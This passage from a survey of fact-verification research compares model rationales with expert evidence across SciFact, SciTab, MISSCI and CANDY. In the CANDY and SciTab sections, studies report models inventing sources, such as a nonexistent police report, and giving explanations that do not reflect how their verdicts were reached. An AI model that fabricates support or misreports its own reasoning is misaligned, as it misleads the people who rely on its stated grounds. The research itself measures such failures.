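Because people may mark different evidence, researchers usually have a second person mark the evidence for some of the claims. In SciFact, annotators independently re-marked 232 claim-abstract pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 for the label and 0.71 for the evidence sentences.

A later comparison on the same dataset found a wider gap. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *MULTIVERS*, had two annotators independently judge 151 pairs and treated the first one's answers as correct. The second annotator scored 89.1 F1 on the verdict but only 67.4 on the sentences. The researchers conclude that experts tend to agree on whether an abstract supports a claim but may disagree about which sentences are the best evidence. A sentence counts as correct only if the verdict is also right, so part of the shortfall comes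 from disagreement about the verdict.

The paper's verifier, also called MULTIVERS, scored 75.0 on the sentences, higher than the second annotator, and 80.9 on the verdict, which was lower. The higher sentence score doesn't mean that it chooses better evidence than an expert, because it trained on about a thousand SciFact claims and may have learned which sentences the annotators tended to mark.

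Even sentences that annotators agree on may be insufficient alone. An annotator examined the marked sentences for 128 SciFact claims and found that in 46 cases they justified the label only in the context of the whole abstract. A verifier trained to reach its verdict from selected sentences alone still scored 70.0 F1 on those 46. Another version, trained on whole abstracts but tested on only the selected sentences, scored 23.1. It often answered that the evidence was insufficient, which Wadden and colleagues consider correct given those sentences. They suggest that the first verifier had learned to give verdicts on insufficient evidence. If so, training on human-marked sentences can itself produce right verdicts with inadequate grounds.

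Agreement on table cells varies too. Three of the researchers behind SemEval-2021 Task 9 marked 102 statements, after finding that crowdworkers' annotations were not good enough for the test set. They agreed completely on 92, disagreed about the verdict on five, and agreed on the verdict but not the evidence on another five. *From Table to Cell* (2026) describes a stricter standard for labelling the cells needed to answer a question. On a verification subset, the cells that all annotators marked had to make up at least 90% of the cells that any of them marked, which for two annotators equals an F1 of about 95%. A majority vote settled disagreements.

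### Marked rows before large language models

Testing table evidence separately from the verdict predates current language models. In *Right for the Right Reason*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2022) worked with smaller models trained for a single task. Earlier studies had found that such models could rely on irrelevant rows, the wording of the claim or knowledge from training instead of the relevant rows.

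The evidence was the box of facts that accompanies many Wikipedia articles. For example, to check the claim that the band Supertramp produced an album lasting less than an hour, a verifier needs the rows for the producer and the length. Five crowdworkers marked rows for each claim in the training set. They did not see the label, in case it influenced their choice. Their selections averaged an F1 of 89.5% against the majority vote, although each worker's choice presumably counted towards that majority.

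Gupta and colleagues then built a two-stage system in which one model selected rows and another gave a verdict after seeing only those rows. On three test sets, the F1 of the selected rows was 84.5%, 86.6% and 72.6%, compared with 88.6%, 89.2% and 88.6% for people. The third set had longer tables on unfamiliar topics. The verdict scores were 77.3%, 71.2% and 68.9%, compared with 74.9%, 65.6% and 64.9% for a similar model given the full table.

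This design prevents unselected rows from influencing the second model's verdict. When a language model receives the whole table and lists some cells, the unlisted cells may still influence its verdict. The selection task was fairly easy, since 92% of the claims needed only one or two rows.

### Adding marked cells to SciTab

Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Table-Text Alignment*, marked the relevant cells for SciTab, whose tables come from computer science papers and are denser than Wikipedia's fact boxes. They started with the 868 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" and left out those labelled "not enough information".

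Four of the researchers marked the evidence. For each claim, an annotator saw the label, the table and its caption, checked that the label was correct, and marked the minimal set of cells needed to reach it. Unlike the crowdworkers in the 2022 study, these annotators knew the label, so they may have looked for cells that confirmed it.

The annotators accepted only 444 claims without changes. They revised 81 and set aside 343 as unclear, malformed or unsupported by the table. Ho and colleagues kept the 444, then dropped 66 for which the annotator had marked every cell and another six with missing values. This left 372 claims, 195 supported and 177 refuted.

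From the annotators' notes, the researchers identified five sources of ambiguity, with an example of each:

| Source of ambiguity | Example |
|---|---|
| Errors in converting the table | A column heading, 0, has merged with the value below it, so the cell reads "0 87.9". |
| Missing context | A claim gives a score in BLEU, a measure of translation quality, but the table calls that column only "B". |
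| Unexpected type of claim | The claim just says that the table lists the scores of different models. |
| Subjective adjectives | The claim calls a result "significant", without a definition or a statistical test. |
| Unclear references | The claim says that "it" closely matches another system, and the table has several candidates. |

A benchmark that scores only labels gives credit for correct answers to such claims, even though a careful reader could not be sure what the claims mean. Removing them makes the comparison of cells fairer, but the results then apply to unusually clear claims. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset by some of the same researchers, tries to retain more context. Its annotators also saw the sentences before the claim, and they could choose a separate label, "subjectively supported", for claims that use words such as "competitive".

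To measure agreement on the SciTab cells, a different annotator marked 137 claims from 50 of the tables again. Against the first annotation, precision was 75.2%, recall was 89.1% and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for individual claims, was 78.0%. The second annotator found most of the first one's cells but also marked a good many others. The four researchers had written the guidelines together, yet they did not always agree on which cells made up the minimal set.

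### Spurious correctness on SciTab

Ho and colleagues tested five language models, all of which now have newer successors. The results below are for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering. To save money, they ran GPT-4o on only 100 claims, chosen to match the balance of labels in the full set.

GPT-4o scored 88.0 macro-F1 on labels but 34.8 on cells. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, scored 81.5 on labels and 50.8 on cells. Readers can calculate spurious correctness directly from the published joint table of label and cell results.

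Of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts, 88 were correct. The model's cells had an F1 of at least 50% in 30 of those cases but not in the other 58, so its spurious correctness is 58/88, or 66%. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 75%. Qwen 2.5 72B reached a correct verdict on 78.0% of claims, 44.1% with passing cells and 33.9% without, so its spurious correctness is 33.9/78.0, or 43%.

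| Model | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness, F1 of at least 50% | Spurious correctness, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 43% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model but did not have the best rationales. More of its correct verdicts failed the check on cells than Qwen 2.5 72B's did.

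In the last column, the model's cells must be identical to the annotator's. Under this rule, none of GPT-4o's correct verdicts has a passing rationale, and Qwen's spurious correctness rises to 73.4/78.0, or 94%. One extra cell is enough to fail, and the second human annotator often marked extra cells, so these results don't establish that nearly all the verdicts had bad reasons. The published agreement figures are averages, so they don't show how many of the annotators' own selections would have passed an exact match.

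The relaxed test is more informative, but it makes errors in both directions. As in the bridge example, a selection can pass without a cell the claim depends on, or fail because it includes too much of the table.

### What a low cell score can mean

Ho and colleagues say their results suggest that the models' predictions "do not stem from faithful reasoning". The scores alone show only a failure of human alignment, since the models often did not list the cells that an annotator had marked.

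These scores call for caution because more than one set of cells may be enough to verify a claim. For example, any two of the three cart figures refute the claim that cart traffic on the Aldmoor Bridge fell from each count to the next. If the annotator marked 210 and 240 and the model lists 240 and 300, the model's reason is just as good, but its F1 is 50% and it fails an exact match. Ho and colleagues compare each selection with a single reference set. They acknowledge that several lines of reasoning may be valid, but argue that the marked cells can still be seen as a minimal, useful set for verifying the claim.

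Alternative evidence sets probably don't explain all the failures. SemEval-2021 Task 9 accepted every minimal set, but a gap remained. The best system in the official ranking scored 65.2% on evidence, while the best score for separating supported from refuted statements was 88.7%. Refuted statements were especially hard and made up 86% of the statements with evidence scores below 30%. These results cover only systems from 2021.

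Models may also score poorly on cells because they have had little practice at listing coordinates. Ho and colleagues note that classification tasks are common in training, whereas selecting cells is probably unfamiliar. Their results for Qwen 2.5 72B fit this explanation. Its cell score rose from 32.8 without examples to 46.7 with four worked examples, and to 50.8 with examples and chain-of-thought prompting, while its label score hardly changed (83.5, 84.7 and 81.5). Much of the original shortfall on cells therefore had little to do with its ability to reach a verdict. GPT-4o's cell score rose by only 2.4 points, so either the explanation fits it less well or four examples were not enough.

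The format of a table can affect citations far more than answers. Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ViTaB-A*, gave models a question, the correct answer and a table, and asked only which cells supported the answer. They also tested how well the models could answer the questions themselves. These are the averages for four small open models, each with about 4 billion parameters:

| Format of the table | Correct answers | Correct cells |
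|---|---|---|
| Image | 48.7% | 33.9% |
| Markdown, a plain-text layout | 55.1% | 25.6% |
| JSON, a nested format for data | 55.2% | 0.9% |

Switching from Markdown to JSON left the answers as accurate as before but almost eliminated correct citations. So a model may be able to extract an answer from a cell in JSON that it cannot name. In Markdown, the models identified the correct row 71.6% of the time but the correct column only 30.0%. A single score for cells does not show that difference, so *TraceBack* (2026) measures precision and recall separately for rows, columns and cells.

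However, practice with the citation format does not ensure that the cited cells support the reasoning. *RSAT* (2026) trained six small models to attach cell references to their reasoning. After training on examples, the models wrote valid references, but their reasoning scored only 0.224 for grounding, which the paper calls faithfulness. Further training with a reward for grounding raised this score to 0.826, while the F1 of the answers rose by just 0.09. So a model may have to learn to cite the right cells separately from learning to answer.

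A model might also use a cell but fail to report it. Ho and colleagues treat labelling and cell selection as separate tasks, and the input for cell selection is only the claim and the table. If the model selects cells independently of labelling the claim, its list is not an account of how it reached the verdict.

The joint table offers a partial check on whether the lists reflect the reasoning behind the verdicts. If they do, lists should pass more often when the verdict is correct. Qwen 2.5 72B's lists passed for 57% of its correct verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. For the two Llama models and the smaller Qwen, the pass rates for correct and wrong verdicts differed by no more than about five percentage points. GPT-4o's lists passed for 30 of its 88 correct verdicts and 7 of its 12 wrong ones. Twelve wrong verdicts are too few to establish a reversal, but for most of these models, a passing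 list is little help in predicting whether the verdict is right.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the marked cells help. They gave four models either the full table, only the marked cells, or the table together with the cells, without any worked examples. The table gives each model's macro-F1 on the labels with the full table, and the change in points under the other two conditions:

| Model | Full table | Change with marked cells only | Change with table and marked cells |
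|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | +3.7 | +9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.2 | +4.9 | +5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.3 | +1.2 | +3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.5 | −2.9 | −1.6 |

The average rises from 69.6 with the table to 71.3 with only the marked cells and 73.9 with both. This supports the researchers' reply about usefulness, since the cells retain most of what the models need. Pointing out the evidence helped the two Llama models, so difficulty in finding it may well have limited their verdicts. Qwen 2.5 72B did slightly worse with the cells than with the table alone. Either it was already finding what it needed, or the rest of the table contained something useful that the annotators left out. Neither possibility suggests that its correct verdicts generally came from ignoring the evidence.

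A test can avoid the problem of reporting by changing the table instead of asking the model for a list. For most supported claims in *SciClaimEval*, annotators altered the evidence so that it no longer supported the claim, for instance by changing a value or swapping two column names. Ho and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model gives the right verdict on both versions. On the test tables, OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since succeeded, scored 81.7 macro-F1 on individual verdicts but got only 65.6% of pairs right. If macro-F1 is close to accuracy here, about a fifth of its correct verdicts were in pairs where it got the other verdict wrong. That share is far below the 66% for GPT-4o, but the models and claims differ, and random guessing would get both verdicts right in a quarter of pairs.

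## Tests against experts' written explanations

A program can count marked sentences or table cells, but prose has no such units. Two explanations may give the same reason in different words, or different reasons in nearly the same words.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people cited a 2005 study as proof that chloroquine, or the related drug hydroxychloroquine, would cure the disease. Scientists reviewed these claims for Science Feedback at least twice. In *Blog posts inaccurately claim that a 2005 NIH study demonstrated the effectiveness*, the reviewers object that an experiment on cell cultures with a different virus can't show that a drug will cure COVID-19 in a living person. In *Still no evidence that hydroxychloroquine can cure or prevent COVID-19*, they write that the results are not enough to show that the drug works in humans or against SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.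 The reviewers give the same two reasons both times, that the study used cells rather than people and that it tested the older SARS virus, but the sentences share few words.

Each review also puts both reasons into one sentence, so anyone grading a model against it has to decide whether matching one is enough. Each also corrects the belief that the US National Institutes of Health was behind the study, an error that is irrelevant to whether the drug works. To avoid such problems, researchers break explanations into parts before comparing them, typically the study's finding, the premise that connects the finding to the claim, and the type of error in that premise.

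### Rebuilding a bad argument

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, built a dataset of false health claims that cite a real study. They treat each claim as the conclusion of an argument with missing steps. The study supplies one accurate premise, *p*₀, which does not support the claim *c* by itself. It does so only in combination with one or more false premises that nobody has stated:

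*p*₀ ⇏ *c*, but {*p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ} ⇒ *c*

The arrow stands for strong support, since few scientific claims follow from a study with logical certainty. For the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, the accurate premise is that chloroquine reduced infection with the coronavirus. The claim also needs these assumptions:

| What the study did | What the claim has to assume | Fallacy |
|---|---|---|
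| It tested the drug on cell cultures. | Results in cells carry over to people, because people consist of cells. | Fallacy of composition |
| It used SARS-CoV-1. | SARS-CoV-2 will behave in the same way. | False equivalence |

Each row is one line of reasoning with a fallacy from a list of nine. A fact-checker refutes the claim by pointing out one such fallacy.

The researchers took their material from HealthFeedback, the health branch of Science Feedback. They found 150 reviews, out of 527, in which a claim misrepresents a scientific publication. Three master's students reconstructed the arguments from the reviewers' text, producing 184 arguments with 435 lines of reasoning, an average of 2.4 per argument.

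These references are incomplete because reviewers write about only the most important errors in a claim, and the students didn't find everything the reviewers wrote. On the 70 arguments that all three students annotated, a student found on average 72.5% of the lines in the merged version.

The fallacy labels are even less stable. When at least two students had found the same line, their chance-corrected agreement on its type was only 0.520. For example, one claim cites a study of the virus's own spike protein to argue that COVID-19 vaccines prevent the repair of damaged DNA. An annotator can call this ambiguity, because "spike protein" covers both the virus's version and the vaccine's, or false equivalence, because the claim assumes that the two behave alike. Glockner and colleagues accepted either label. A test that accepts only one would fail a model for a choice on which trained annotators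 differ.

They then gave two models the claim, the accurate premise and the relevant fact about the study, and asked for the false premise. Both models, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, have long since had successors. METEOR, the word-overlap metric from the first AVeriTeC round, and BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning, compared each answer with the reference. The researchers also read 60 answers from each model and judged whether the premise really bridged the gap between study and claim:

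| Answer | METEOR | BERTScore | Accepted by human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself, repeated | 0.181 | 0.611 | not graded |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.253 | 0.627 | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.238 | 0.613 | 86.7% |

Both metrics scored Llama 2 above GPT-4, although human graders accepted only a sixth of Llama 2's premises. Llama 2 often copied parts of its input, which may have raised its scores. By BERTScore, GPT-4 was barely better than a program that repeats the claim. The best automatic measure in the study had a correlation of only 0.209 with human judgement. The graders also accepted GPT-4's fallacy label in only 50.3% of cases, so it often gave a usable reason but named the wrong fallacy.

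### From paraphrases to the studies themselves

MISSCI gives models an easy version of the problem, because its facts about each study are paraphrases of what an expert wrote to expose the error. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the paraphrases with passages from the studies. The new dataset, MISSCIPLUS, has 114 arguments, 84 of them for testing.

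Annotators could link only 72.0% of the undermining facts to a passage. Some facts come from a figure, from several passages together or from the study as a whole. A model that is given only selected passages may therefore be unable to give the expert's reason, however well it interprets them.

Fallacy types alone were a poor basis for comparison. The hydroxychloroquine claim contains a second false equivalence, the assumption that hydroxychloroquine has the same effect as chloroquine. If a model answers "false equivalence", the label could refer to the problem with the viruses or the one with the drugs. Glockner and colleagues therefore scored models both by type alone and by a stricter rule that also required the model's premise to address the same gap as the reference. With its best-performing prompt, GPT-4 Turbo recovered 51.9% of the reference lines by type and 25.2% under the stricter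 rule. About half of its apparent matches had the right label but a different reason or no clear reason. The lower figure is approximate, because a small language model judged whether the premises matched and was right about 80% of the time.

MISSCIPLUS also allowed researchers to look for lucky rejections without comparing written explanations. They gave the 84 claims, with passages from the cited studies, to small models trained for scientific fact-checking. The models labelled between 37% and 56% of the claims as supported, depending on their training data, and any other verdict counted as a correct rejection. Their predictions hardly changed when a passage that supplied the accurate premise also contained the undermining fact. Passages with only the undermining fact moved predictions towards "not enough information", but so did passages unrelated to the claim. Many of the correct rejections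 probably occurred because the model treated the passages as irrelevant, not because it detected the flaw.

### The typed reasoning graph

Ghafoor and colleagues used the same 84 test claims to compare the reasons of newer models with those of experts. Besides GPT-5, they tested Claude Opus 4.7, which also has successors by now, and Qwen3-32B. Their method turns each explanation into a typed reasoning graph, a diagram in which every piece of text has a label for its role:

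1. The model receives a claim and the cited study, either in full or as selected passages. It returns a verdict ("correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information") and a justification of three to ten sentences.
2. For explanations of an "incorrect" verdict, a language model copies out, word for word, the description of the study, the study's result and every sentence that counts against the claim.
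3. It combines each of those sentences with the description and the result, and assigns one of MISSCI's nine fallacies to the combination. This is one line of reasoning, which the paper calls a sub-graph. If no fallacy fits, the sentence drops out.
4. The lines go up against a graph of the HealthFeedback review. A line is human-aligned if it has the same fallacy type as one of the expert's lines and means much the same. For the meaning, a language model rates pairs of texts from 0 (different topics) to 5 (completely equivalent).
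5. Lines that don't match go through further checks of whether they are grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

The third step limits what the results can cover because it excludes from the count any objection, good or bad, that fits none of the nine fallacies.

The table shows how often each model reached the expected verdict with the more detailed of two prompts, and for how many claims its reasoning was human-aligned:

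| Model | "Incorrect" verdicts, full study | "Incorrect" verdicts, selected passages | Claims with human-aligned reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 69% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 77% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 48% | 8.3% |

The last column corresponds to 27, 13 and 7 of the 84 claims. Qwen3-32B reached the correct verdict about as often as GPT-5 but gave the expert's reasons for half as many claims. If human alignment were the test of a right rationale, more than half of GPT-5's correct verdicts and about four fifths of the other two models' would be spurious.

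### Different from the expert and still right

That conclusion would be badly wrong, because most of the reasons that failed to match the expert's were good ones. In one of the paper's examples, about a hydroxychloroquine claim, the expert's review, as the researchers coded it, lists one fallacy, hasty generalisation (drawing a broad conclusion from too little evidence). The model's explanation lists that fallacy and a second one, the fallacy of exclusion (leaving out information that undermines the claim). The second fallacy fails the comparison because it isn't in the review, but it passed the other three checks, so it is a good reason that the expert did not give, like the Aldmoor Bridge's anniversary.

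Across all the lines of reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Lines of reasoning | Match the expert | Differ but pass the checks | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19.0% | 62.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10.2% | 70.1% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 11.9% | 75.0% | 13.1% |

These are percentages of lines, whereas the 32.1%, 15.5% and 8.3% above are percentages of claims. (Claude's 84 lines equal the number of claims by coincidence.) Qwen3-32B is ahead of Claude by claims but behind it by lines, mainly because Claude reached the expected verdict less often and so had fewer explanations to compare.

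For GPT-5, 128 lines differed from the expert's, and 29 of those failed the later checks. Treating every difference as an error would therefore overstate the number of bad lines by a factor of 4.4 for GPT-5, 4.6 for Qwen3-32B and 6.7 for Claude.

A rejected line was not necessarily wrong, because a line had to earn full marks for both relevance and sufficiency to be accepted. Most rejected lines got partial marks. Of GPT-5's 29 rejected lines, only 10 contained something the study didn't support. The other 19 were grounded in the study but left out a step or made too weak a case.

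The rejection rate for lines does not measure the rate of spurious correctness either. An explanation with one weak line and one sound line still adequately supports its verdict, and 29 rejected lines could come from 29 explanations or from a dozen.

The checks may also have been too lenient. In MISSCI, the fallacy of exclusion was the most common label, and Glockner and colleagues note that it could in theory apply to every gap between a study and a false claim, since each involves some fact the claim ignores. They told annotators to prefer a more specific fallacy where one fitted. Exclusion is also among the most frequent labels in the reasoning graphs. A model that outputs "the claim ignores important details of the study" will seldom be wrong about a claim that misrepresents its source, but producing that explanation may take little understanding. The sufficiency check should catch the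 least informative versions of it, if the three language models that performed the check were strict enough.

### One kind of claim and one annotator

Every claim in the test is false, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would get all 84 verdicts right. This makes the effect of the prompt hard to interpret. Given the full study, GPT-5 called 32.5% of the claims incorrect with a short prompt and 74.6% with the detailed one. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 39.7% to 73.4%. The fact-checking prompt printed in the paper includes a question about which parts of the study the claim has "distorted or exaggerated". Because the test has no true claims, its results can't show whether the models became better at detecting distortion or just more likely to call any claim distorted.

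In preliminary experiments for MISSCIPLUS, Glockner and colleagues asked language models which fallacies a claim involved. The models reported fallacies in 85–99% of false claims and 78–99% of true ones. The models in the later study also called more than three quarters of the claims incorrect when given no evidence, so they could have reached that verdict from memory or habit.

One of the paper's authors coded the expert reviews, without a second annotator to compare against. In MISSCI, a single student missed more than a quarter of the lines, so this coding probably also misses some of the experts' reasons. A model could then repeat an expert's argument and still be counted as different.

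The same author made the final decisions about grounding, and knew which model had written each statement. An automatic check came first, based on five factual questions that GPT-5 wrote about each statement. It flagged too many statements as unsupported, partly because its questions were too generic, so the author reread the flagged ones and restored those that the study did support. Ghafoor and colleagues report that this rereading made a difference of 5 to 19 percentage points, but their results table implies a wider range, with the share of grounded statements rising by 12 points for GPT-5, 13 for Claude and 31 for Qwen3-32B. Without the rereading, at least 40% of Qwen3-32B's statements would have failed, twice the published figure. The automatic check was evidently poor, but much of the case for Qwen3-32B's reasoning therefore depends on one person's unblinded judgment.

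The percentages are also imprecise because there are so few claims. The 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 43% for GPT-5's 32.1% and about 9% to 25% for Qwen3-32B's 15.5%. The three rejection rates are too close to rank the models.

The models may have seen the HealthFeedback reviews in training, which would inflate their agreement with the experts. Ghafoor and colleagues also tested them on ten newer false claims, from 2025 and 2026. Human alignment was 64.7% for GPT-5, 27.8% for Claude and 11.8% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5's score rose on the newer claims, though it should have dropped if the model had been relying on memorized reviews. Ten claims are too few to rule out memorization, and the size of the increase mostly shows how much the score depends on which claims are tested.

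### Counting flawed explanations in CANDY

Annotators can also look for errors in a model's reasons rather than check whether they match the expert's. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for Chinese news claims, about half of them false. The models received a claim and its approximate date but no evidence. They wrote five factual statements as their reasons and then decided whether the claim was a rumour. Eleven models, most of which now have successors, each explained their verdicts on 2,000 claims.

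Ten master's students compared the resulting 22,000 explanations with evidence from Chinese fact-checking sites and other official sources. Two students labelled each explanation independently, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, again corrected for chance, was 0.76. They found 4,891 flawed explanations and sorted them into seven types:

| Flaw in the explanation | With a wrong verdict | With a correct verdict | Share with a correct verdict |
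|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 1,571 | 132 | 7.8% |
| Real facts, misstated | 1,269 | 71 | 5.3% |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | 658 | 58 | 8.1% |
| Too cautious to be informative | 424 | 27 | 6.0% |
| Misreading of the claim | 294 | 68 | 18.8% |
| Self-contradiction | 242 | 72 | 22.9% |
| Off the task | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 4,463 | 428 | 8.8% |

Of the 4,891 flawed explanations, 428 (8.8%) accompanied a correct verdict. The paper describes the 8.8% as the share of correct results that had a flawed explanation, but its table doesn't support that reading.

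The rate of spurious correctness is 428 divided by the number of correct verdicts among the 22,000. The paper doesn't report that number, but at least 4,463 verdicts were wrong, so at most 17,537 were correct and the rate is at least 2.4%. The true rate is probably not much higher. It would be below 4% even if only half of the verdicts were correct, and every one of these models got more than half right on the full dataset.

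This is a low rate for a test with two labels, where a bad reason should often lead to the right answer by luck. The types of error suggest that fabricated evidence is harder to notice when it supports a true conclusion, so the count of 132 is probably too low. For example, a model accepted the false claim that a butcher in Jilin Province killed 12 people over a land dispute. It cited a police report and confirmation from the local government, although the police had found that no such case occurred. Had the murders been real, the model could have invented the same report, and an annotator who compared the explanation with the evidence might well have found nothing wrong.

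The researchers' own experiment supports this. They took 200 claims for which GPT-4o had fabricated facts and reworded them to state that the event had not happened. GPT-4o fabricated facts again in 93% of its answers, and 57% of its explanations reversed to agree with the new wording. When the researchers rephrased the claims as questions, the fabrication rate fell to 14%. A model that invents support for any claim it is given will be right whenever the claim is true.

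Self-contradictions show the opposite pattern, with nearly a quarter of them appearing alongside a correct verdict. Guo, Yang and colleagues report that in more than nine in ten of these errors, the model has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion from them. In their example, a model states that Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018 but gives the total as eight years. Such a mistake makes the explanation worse, but the verdict can still be correct if it depends on something else.

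### Comparing the two sets of errors

The labels in the two studies look alike but describe different things. In a reasoning graph, "hasty generalisation" is a mistake in the claim, which the model deserves credit for noticing. "Overgeneralised reasoning" in CANDY is the model's own mistake, for instance when it accepts a figure of 100 billion yuan in farm subsidies merely because the amount doesn't seem exaggerated. The proper counterpart to CANDY's types is the set of grounds on which Ghafoor and colleagues rejected a line of reasoning:

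| Fault | Reasoning graphs, rejected lines from all three models | CANDY, flawed explanations with a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that the evidence or the facts don't support | 26 of 65 | 203 of 428 |
| Reasons too weak or too vague for the verdict | 39 of 65 | 85 of 428 |
| Self-contradiction or misreading of the claim | no separate category | 140 of 428 |

Unsupported statements are the largest group in CANDY, while weak reasons are the larger group in the reasoning graphs. The information given to the models may explain the difference. CANDY's models had to produce five factual statements from memory about events they might never have encountered. Ghafoor and colleagues gave their models a study to read, so those models had less need to invent facts, and more of their errors could be objections that were true but insufficient.

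The studies also used different standards for accepting an explanation. Ghafoor and colleagues accepted a line that differed from the expert's only if it was fully relevant and fully sufficient, and on that basis they rejected 65 of 369 lines, about 18%. CANDY's students counted an explanation as sound if they found no identifiable flaw, even if it gave little support for its verdict.

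## Experiments that change the evidence or the reasoning

An explanation can match an expert's reasons without having influenced the verdict. Researchers can't detect this by reading the explanation more closely, so they remove or alter a stated reason, run the verifier again and check whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a verifier labels the Aldmoor Bridge claim "supported" and cites the sentence about May 1894. A researcher deletes that sentence. If the verdict changes to "not enough information", the verifier probably needed it. If the verdict stays the same, it may rest on something else:

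- the wording of the claim, if most training claims about things that "opened before" some year happened to be true
- a remembered fact, if the bridge's opening date was in the training data
- the rest of the evidence, such as the sentence about the 1899 anniversary

A single deletion cannot show whether a verifier is falling back on the anniversary, which is legitimate, or relying on wording or memory, which is not.

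### Verdicts from the wording of a claim

The simplest intervention is to remove all the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model, on FEVER's claims alone. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label. That was only about 8 points below NSMN, a leading system that did see the evidence.

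Much of this came from the way annotators had written the false claims, which was often to add a negation. To find the giveaway phrases, the researchers ranked them by local mutual information:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) · log(*p*(*l*|*w*) / *p*(*l*))

Here *w* is a phrase and *l* is a label. The logarithm measures how strongly the phrase is associated with the label, and the factor in front of it favours common phrases, since a rare phrase would help with few claims. "Did not" ranked highest for refuted claims. Of the training claims containing it, 83% were labelled "refuted", compared with 90% for "yet to". Both phrases predicted the label even more reliably in the development set, so a model that learned them scored well there too.

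BERT had also been trained on Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's evidence, so it might have memorized some of the answers. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older claim-only classifier twice. Its accuracy was 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, so most of the advantage over the 33.3% baseline remained without pretrained word knowledge. Today's models have memorized far more than that classifier could, so the result is weak evidence about them.

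The researchers then built a test set in which wording cannot help. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair that states a contrary fact, and combined the two pairs:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is English | Evidence: Tim Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | supported | refuted |
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | refuted | supported |

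Each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a model that uses only the claim, or relies on a stored fact such as Roth being English, will get half the answers right. On the resulting 956 pairs, NSMN's accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 81.8% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims. BERT's accuracy, this time with evidence, fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

Changing the training helped only a little. BERT's score rose to 61.6% when the researchers gave more weight to claims that broke the pattern, such as true claims containing "did not". *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists a later method that reached 66.25%, still far below the usual FEVER scores.

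Claim-only accuracy also depends on the number of labels. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a claim-only version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.50% on FEVER with three labels. With only two labels, after claims labelled "not enough information" were removed, it scored 79.09%, compared with 92.24% for a version also given the evidence.

### Removing evidence that the verdict needs

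Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) made smaller cuts to the evidence in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. They removed whole sentences, or optional parts of a sentence such as a date, a number or an adverb, so that the rest stayed grammatical. They trained three small models on each of three datasets and used only claims that all three models had labelled correctly with the full evidence. Annotators, who were told not to use their own knowledge, then judged whether the shortened evidence was still enough to check the claim.

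In 1,000 cases, all three models judged the shortened evidence sufficient, but the annotators disagreed in 430. In those 430 cases, the models' verdicts were correct by the original label but lacked adequate evidence. The annotators disagreed much more often when a whole sentence had been removed (275 of 400 cases) than when a smaller part had (155 of 600). In another 1,000 cases, all three models judged the evidence insufficient, and the annotators agreed in 972. The models were therefore reliable when they all found the evidence insufficient, but not when they all found it sufficient.

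The models also detected a missing date in 63% of cases, but a missing adverb in only 21%. For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows only that he revised it, and a verifier that matches names and topics will easily miss the difference.

In the other 570 cases, the models were right to keep their verdict, because the missing text was irrelevant (524 cases) or the remaining evidence repeated it (46). Counting every unchanged verdict as a failure would therefore have been wrong more often than right. Atanasova and colleagues could avoid that mistake because people had read each shortened text, an expensive step that most later studies skip.

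The study didn't establish whether the 430 unsupported verdicts came from wording or from memory. Some of the weakness came from the training data, since BERT's F1 at telling sufficient from insufficient evidence rose from 58 to 75 on one dataset after the researchers added examples with missing evidence. Larger models still have the problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites later work in which large language models tended to answer rather than abstain when the text they were given was insufficient.

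### Verdicts from memory

The comparison of models with expert reviewers by Ghafoor and colleagues includes a condition without evidence. The models judged the same 84 false health claims from what they had learned in training. The table compares this with the condition in which they received the full study and the detailed prompt, averaged over three runs:

| Model | "Incorrect", no evidence | "Incorrect", full study | "Correct", no evidence | "Correct", full study |
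|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.92% | 74.60% | 7.54% | 15.87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.14% | 73.41% | 4.76% | 23.81% |
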